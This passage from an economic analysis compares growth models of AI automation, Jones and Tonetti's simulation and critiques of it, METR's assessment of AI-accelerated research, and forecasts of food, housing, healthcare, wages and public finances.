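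The last row of the table explains why the two versions differ so much. Φ measures how strongly extra output leads to still more output through research and automation. Below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and above one it keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for how long an explosion takes:

years until the explosion = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × growth rate at the start)

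For the computer version this is 1 ÷ (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes almost 40, because people still have to do some of the tasks for most of that time. The version based on past patterns, at 0.95, is so close to the border that a small error in the data could put it on the other side. Even that would hardly matter to anyone alive, because with a Φ of 1.05 and initial growth of 2 percent, the formula gives a thousand years. It is more useful to know how soon growth speeds up than whether it would eventually explode.

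The estimates have also changed between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, output was 4 percent above its old path by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. By May, Jones put 2040 growth in the fast version at 13 percent, up from 9.6 percent. The version based on past patterns starts slowly in every draft.

### Could the last weak links give way sooner?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to the January draft. Coey finds the draft's account of past automation reasonable but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind, because almost nothing in it is specific to AI.

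In the simulation, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in the same proportion. One of Coey's objections is that real companies would concentrate on whatever is holding up production, because that is most profitable. This seems right, and it should remove the last weak links sooner than the simulation implies. It helps less where the obstacle is a shortage of building permits, because inventions are unlikely to change how city councils vote.

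Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers. Jones and Tonetti assume that the number of human workers grows by 1 percent a year, while the number of AI copies could double in months if companies bought enough chips. For office work, this removes the main limit on growth. For physical tasks, such as installing a boiler, the limit remains until there are capable robots.

Another objection is to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that ideas get harder to find. With their numbers, research effort has to rise eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Coey asks whether this will still hold when AI can search and combine all earlier work. If research effort had to rise only fourfold and nothing else in the model changed, Φ in the version based on past patterns would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. But by the rough formula,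 the explosion would still take about 120 years, starting from 2 percent growth. Making ideas easier to find would not produce fast growth soon unless machines also took over tasks much faster from the beginning.

Coey offers these as suggestions and admits that "it takes a model to beat a model." Other economists have built such models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn new tasks from data while the economy accumulates more machines. Either process alone produces only finite growth, but the two reinforce each other and together can make output infinite in finite time. That result assumes that all tasks are alike, which ignores the difference between writing code and lifting a patient.

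*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out the conditions under which people would remain necessary. (Moravec's paradox is that some things that are easy for people, such as walking over rubble, are hard for machines.) If computing power has an upper limit, it is enough for some essential physical tasks to be very expensive to automate. If computing power grows without limit, at least one essential physical task must be impossible to automate. It is hard to name such a task in building or nursing. The case that people will always be necessary is therefore weak, but the case that they will be necessary for several more decades is much better.

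### Robots that build robots

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts faster progress than Jones does. Jones doubts that machines will soon rewire a renovated building or look after a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. After that, weak links would still limit growth, but they would be things like energy supply.

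The blogger doesn't dispute the simulation's logic. Once the weak links are no longer human labour, the elasticity that slows everything down stops mattering, so the disagreement is almost entirely about when robots will be able to do general physical work. The blogger reads Jones's slow version as putting this in the 2040s or later.

This key question is much easier to argue about than an elasticity, but the argument for 2030 is weak where it extends a trend in computer work to physical work. The trend comes from charts of how long a task AI can complete, which mostly cover software and other work at a computer. Two research demonstrations of dexterous robots support the extension to physical tasks, but neither robot does a full day's work in unfamiliar homes. The blogger says that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. If so, progress depends on motors, robot hands and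 factories, which have improved more slowly than software.

If such robots do arrive, the labour that goes into a house or a hospital stay could become almost free. A hypothetical robot might cost $20,000, need another $10,000 for repairs and interest over five years, and work 6,000 hours a year. Its labour would then cost $1 an hour, plus perhaps 10 cents for electricity, compared with $30 for a person. Having robots build the robots might halve the $1, but that would save only another 50 cents an hour.

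Robots that build robots matter more for speed. A million robots become a billion in ten years if their number doubles every year, or in thirty if it doubles every three years. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describes AI as letting capital "self-replicate" and finds that this typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share of income.

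None of these growth models includes a price for food or rent, but growth does show how fast things in general become more affordable. When income per person grows by 2 percent a year after inflation, prices on average halve relative to average income in 35 years.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Years for the average price to halve relative to average income |
|---|---|---|
| The last 150 years | 2% | 35 |
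| Past patterns continue, in 2075 | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economy like the computer industry, in 2040 (March draft) | 9.6% | 7.6 |
| Same, May figures | 13% | 5.7 |
| Bayesian Investor, in 2040 | at least 30% | 2.6 or less |
| Altman's 2021 schedule | 41% | 2 |

Altman's schedule therefore requires faster growth than even the fast simulation reaches by 2040, though the blogger's forecast comes close. These figures are averages, and in a boom like that, prices of manufactured goods would fall much faster than the average, while prices of well-placed land would probably rise.

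### Evidence from AI research itself

Some of the disagreement is about whether AI can already speed up the making of better AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the main finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year.

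The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This makes it harder to assume that AI will continue past patterns of automation. It also supports Coey's complaint that the simulation has no separate feedback from AI to AI research. The most cautious forecasts also look hard to defend if the systems themselves are now improving twice as fast. For example, Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade.

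These findings are much less informative about physical work. AI research is close to the ideal case for automation because it is largely writing code and running tests with clear answers, yet slow tasks limit the gains even there. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR (2026) inferred a much smaller gain in a researcher's total output, which coding tools had more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Nursing and house building have more of these slow tasks.

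### Forecasts for food, housing and healthcare

In a July 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen went through the household budget and made forecasts for about the next five years. He expects slow progress, and mostly doesn't blame AI for it.

For housing, he points to limits on supply and says AI could raise rents by making it more profitable to live near other talented people. AI could also make it easier to live somewhere remote, such as Maine. A household that moved from a $2,500 flat to a $1,300 one would pay about half as much, but a rent index would show no change because neither flat's rent had fallen. Altman also told Cowen that housing looked very hard, so an optimist and a sceptic about prices agree on the largest item in the household budget.

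Altman bet that food prices would fall within a decade. Cowen thinks AI could lower them in twenty years, through better crops, irrigation and weather forecasts, but notes that farm improvements spread slowly and that much of rural Mexico still farms without tractors. The food dollar suggests a different reason for doubt, since halving everything that farms charge would make food only 6 percent cheaper. A large fall would have to come from factories, shops and kitchens, which Cowen doesn't discuss. Some of that work, such as moving boxes in a warehouse, looks easier to automate than picking strawberries.

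Cowen later told Altman that he expects healthcare spending to rise, and he imagines most people living to 97. Longer lives alone wouldn't raise the total if care also got much cheaper. At today's average of about $15,000 a year, 79 years of care cost roughly $1.2 million. If AI halved the cost of care and added 18 years, each needing twice as much care as an average year does now, the lifetime total would fall to about $860,000. Cowen's prediction therefore depends on people also getting much more treatment each year. The history of medical spending suggests they will, but the cost of care has never halved before.

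Cowen and those who expect fast growth disagree partly about timing. His five-year forecast ends in 2030, when Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to be just arriving, so both could be right about 2030 and still disagree completely about 2040. For the next five years, Cowen's forecast seems more likely to be right, because METR's results don't bear on the permits, payment rules and slow-changing habits on which he bases it.

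### Data centres and prices in the meantime

AI also uses resources that households need, including a great deal of electricity for data centres. Cowen warned that greater demand for energy could well make food more expensive in the short run. Farms, food factories, lorries and refrigerators all use energy. But the effect on food prices is probably small. If energy makes up 4 cents of the food dollar, a 10 percent rise in energy prices would raise food prices by 0.4 percent. The latest official breakdown doesn't show this pressure yet, since the value added by energy companies in the food chain fell 7.8 percent between 2023 and 2024.

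Households would feel higher electricity prices more directly. For a family that pays $150 a month for electricity, a 10 percent increase costs $180 a year. How much data centres add to a family's bill depends on local power supply and on whether regulators make the data centres pay for the new lines and power stations they need.

Building labour could matter more. Data centres need electricians, plumbers and cooling engineers, who also work on houses. Lynch reports that shortages of construction workers were already pushing up wages in home building. If competition from data centres raised builders' pay by another 10 percent, a new house like those in the survey would cost about $17,000 more, again assuming that site labour makes up 40 percent of construction costs.

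The builders' figures are only weak evidence of this. Electrical work rose from 4.6 percent of construction costs in 2019 to 6.4 percent in 2024, and heating and cooling rose from 4.8 to 6.3 percent. Data centres may not be the cause, because electrical work had already reached 6.1 percent in 2022, before most of the AI building boom, and ordinary plumbing rose by a similar amount over the whole period. A different set of builders also answers each survey, so the figures are not strictly comparable from year to year.

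These pressures should ease once power companies have added capacity and more people have trained as electricians, but in the scenarios with the fastest growth they would first get worse. A country that doubled its stock of robots every year would need factories, copper and electricity on a much larger scale than today's data centres do, and it would need much of that before the robots had made anything cheaper.

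### Who could buy cheap goods if wages fell?

The sums at the start of this section assume free labour, which would make food 54 percent cheaper but leave nobody earning a wage. If competition from machines instead lowered all wages by 70 percent, and sellers passed on the whole saving, food would get about 38 percent cheaper (70 percent of 54), but people who live on wages would have 70 percent less to spend. A meal that once took an hour's work to buy would take about two hours. Retired people with savings would gain, and so would anyone who owned shares or land.

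When lower wages are the only thing that lowers prices, prices fall less than wages, because wages are only part of the price. Workers can buy more if the machines also raise output enough to keep wages up. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti, nearly all income eventually goes to workers if a last few tasks always require people, but workers' share falls to zero if machines can do everything. In the version based on past patterns, the two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell which one we are on from wages holding up in the 2030s.

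Jones notes that labour is the main thing many people have to trade for what they consume, but that a world in which AI changes everything would also be extremely rich, with a great deal to redistribute. In the fast simulation, income per person in 2040 is 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been. A fifth of national income, shared equally, would then give everyone almost half of what the average income would have been without AI. That could comfortably cover food and basic healthcare, provided a government managed to collect it.

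European governments may have difficulty collecting the money for healthcare, because they pay for most of it from taxes and tax labour more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* estimates what happens when automation makes the EU economy 12 percent larger. If public services grow to meet demand, budget deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of total income. Almost all of this rise comes from income shifting to capital, and less than a tenth of a point comes from the Baumol effect. If governments instead keep services at their old level, deficits fall by about 1.5 points, but patients get no more care even though the country is richer. Wages rise in the main version of the model, where investors bring in as much capital as firms want, but fall if the amount of capital is fixed.

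Few forecasts consider that lost wages could cause a slump. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) explicitly leaves this out by assuming that output always stays at its potential, however many people lose their jobs. A slump would lower some prices, as the Depression did, but that wouldn't help people who were out of work.

Who owns the new capital matters for countries as well as families. In the European model, government deficits rise when foreign investors supply that capital, even if public services don't grow, because income paid abroad isn't subject to domestic consumption taxes or, sometimes, capital taxes. A country that rents its robots and AI systems from foreign companies could therefore have cheaper goods and still struggle to pay for its hospitals.
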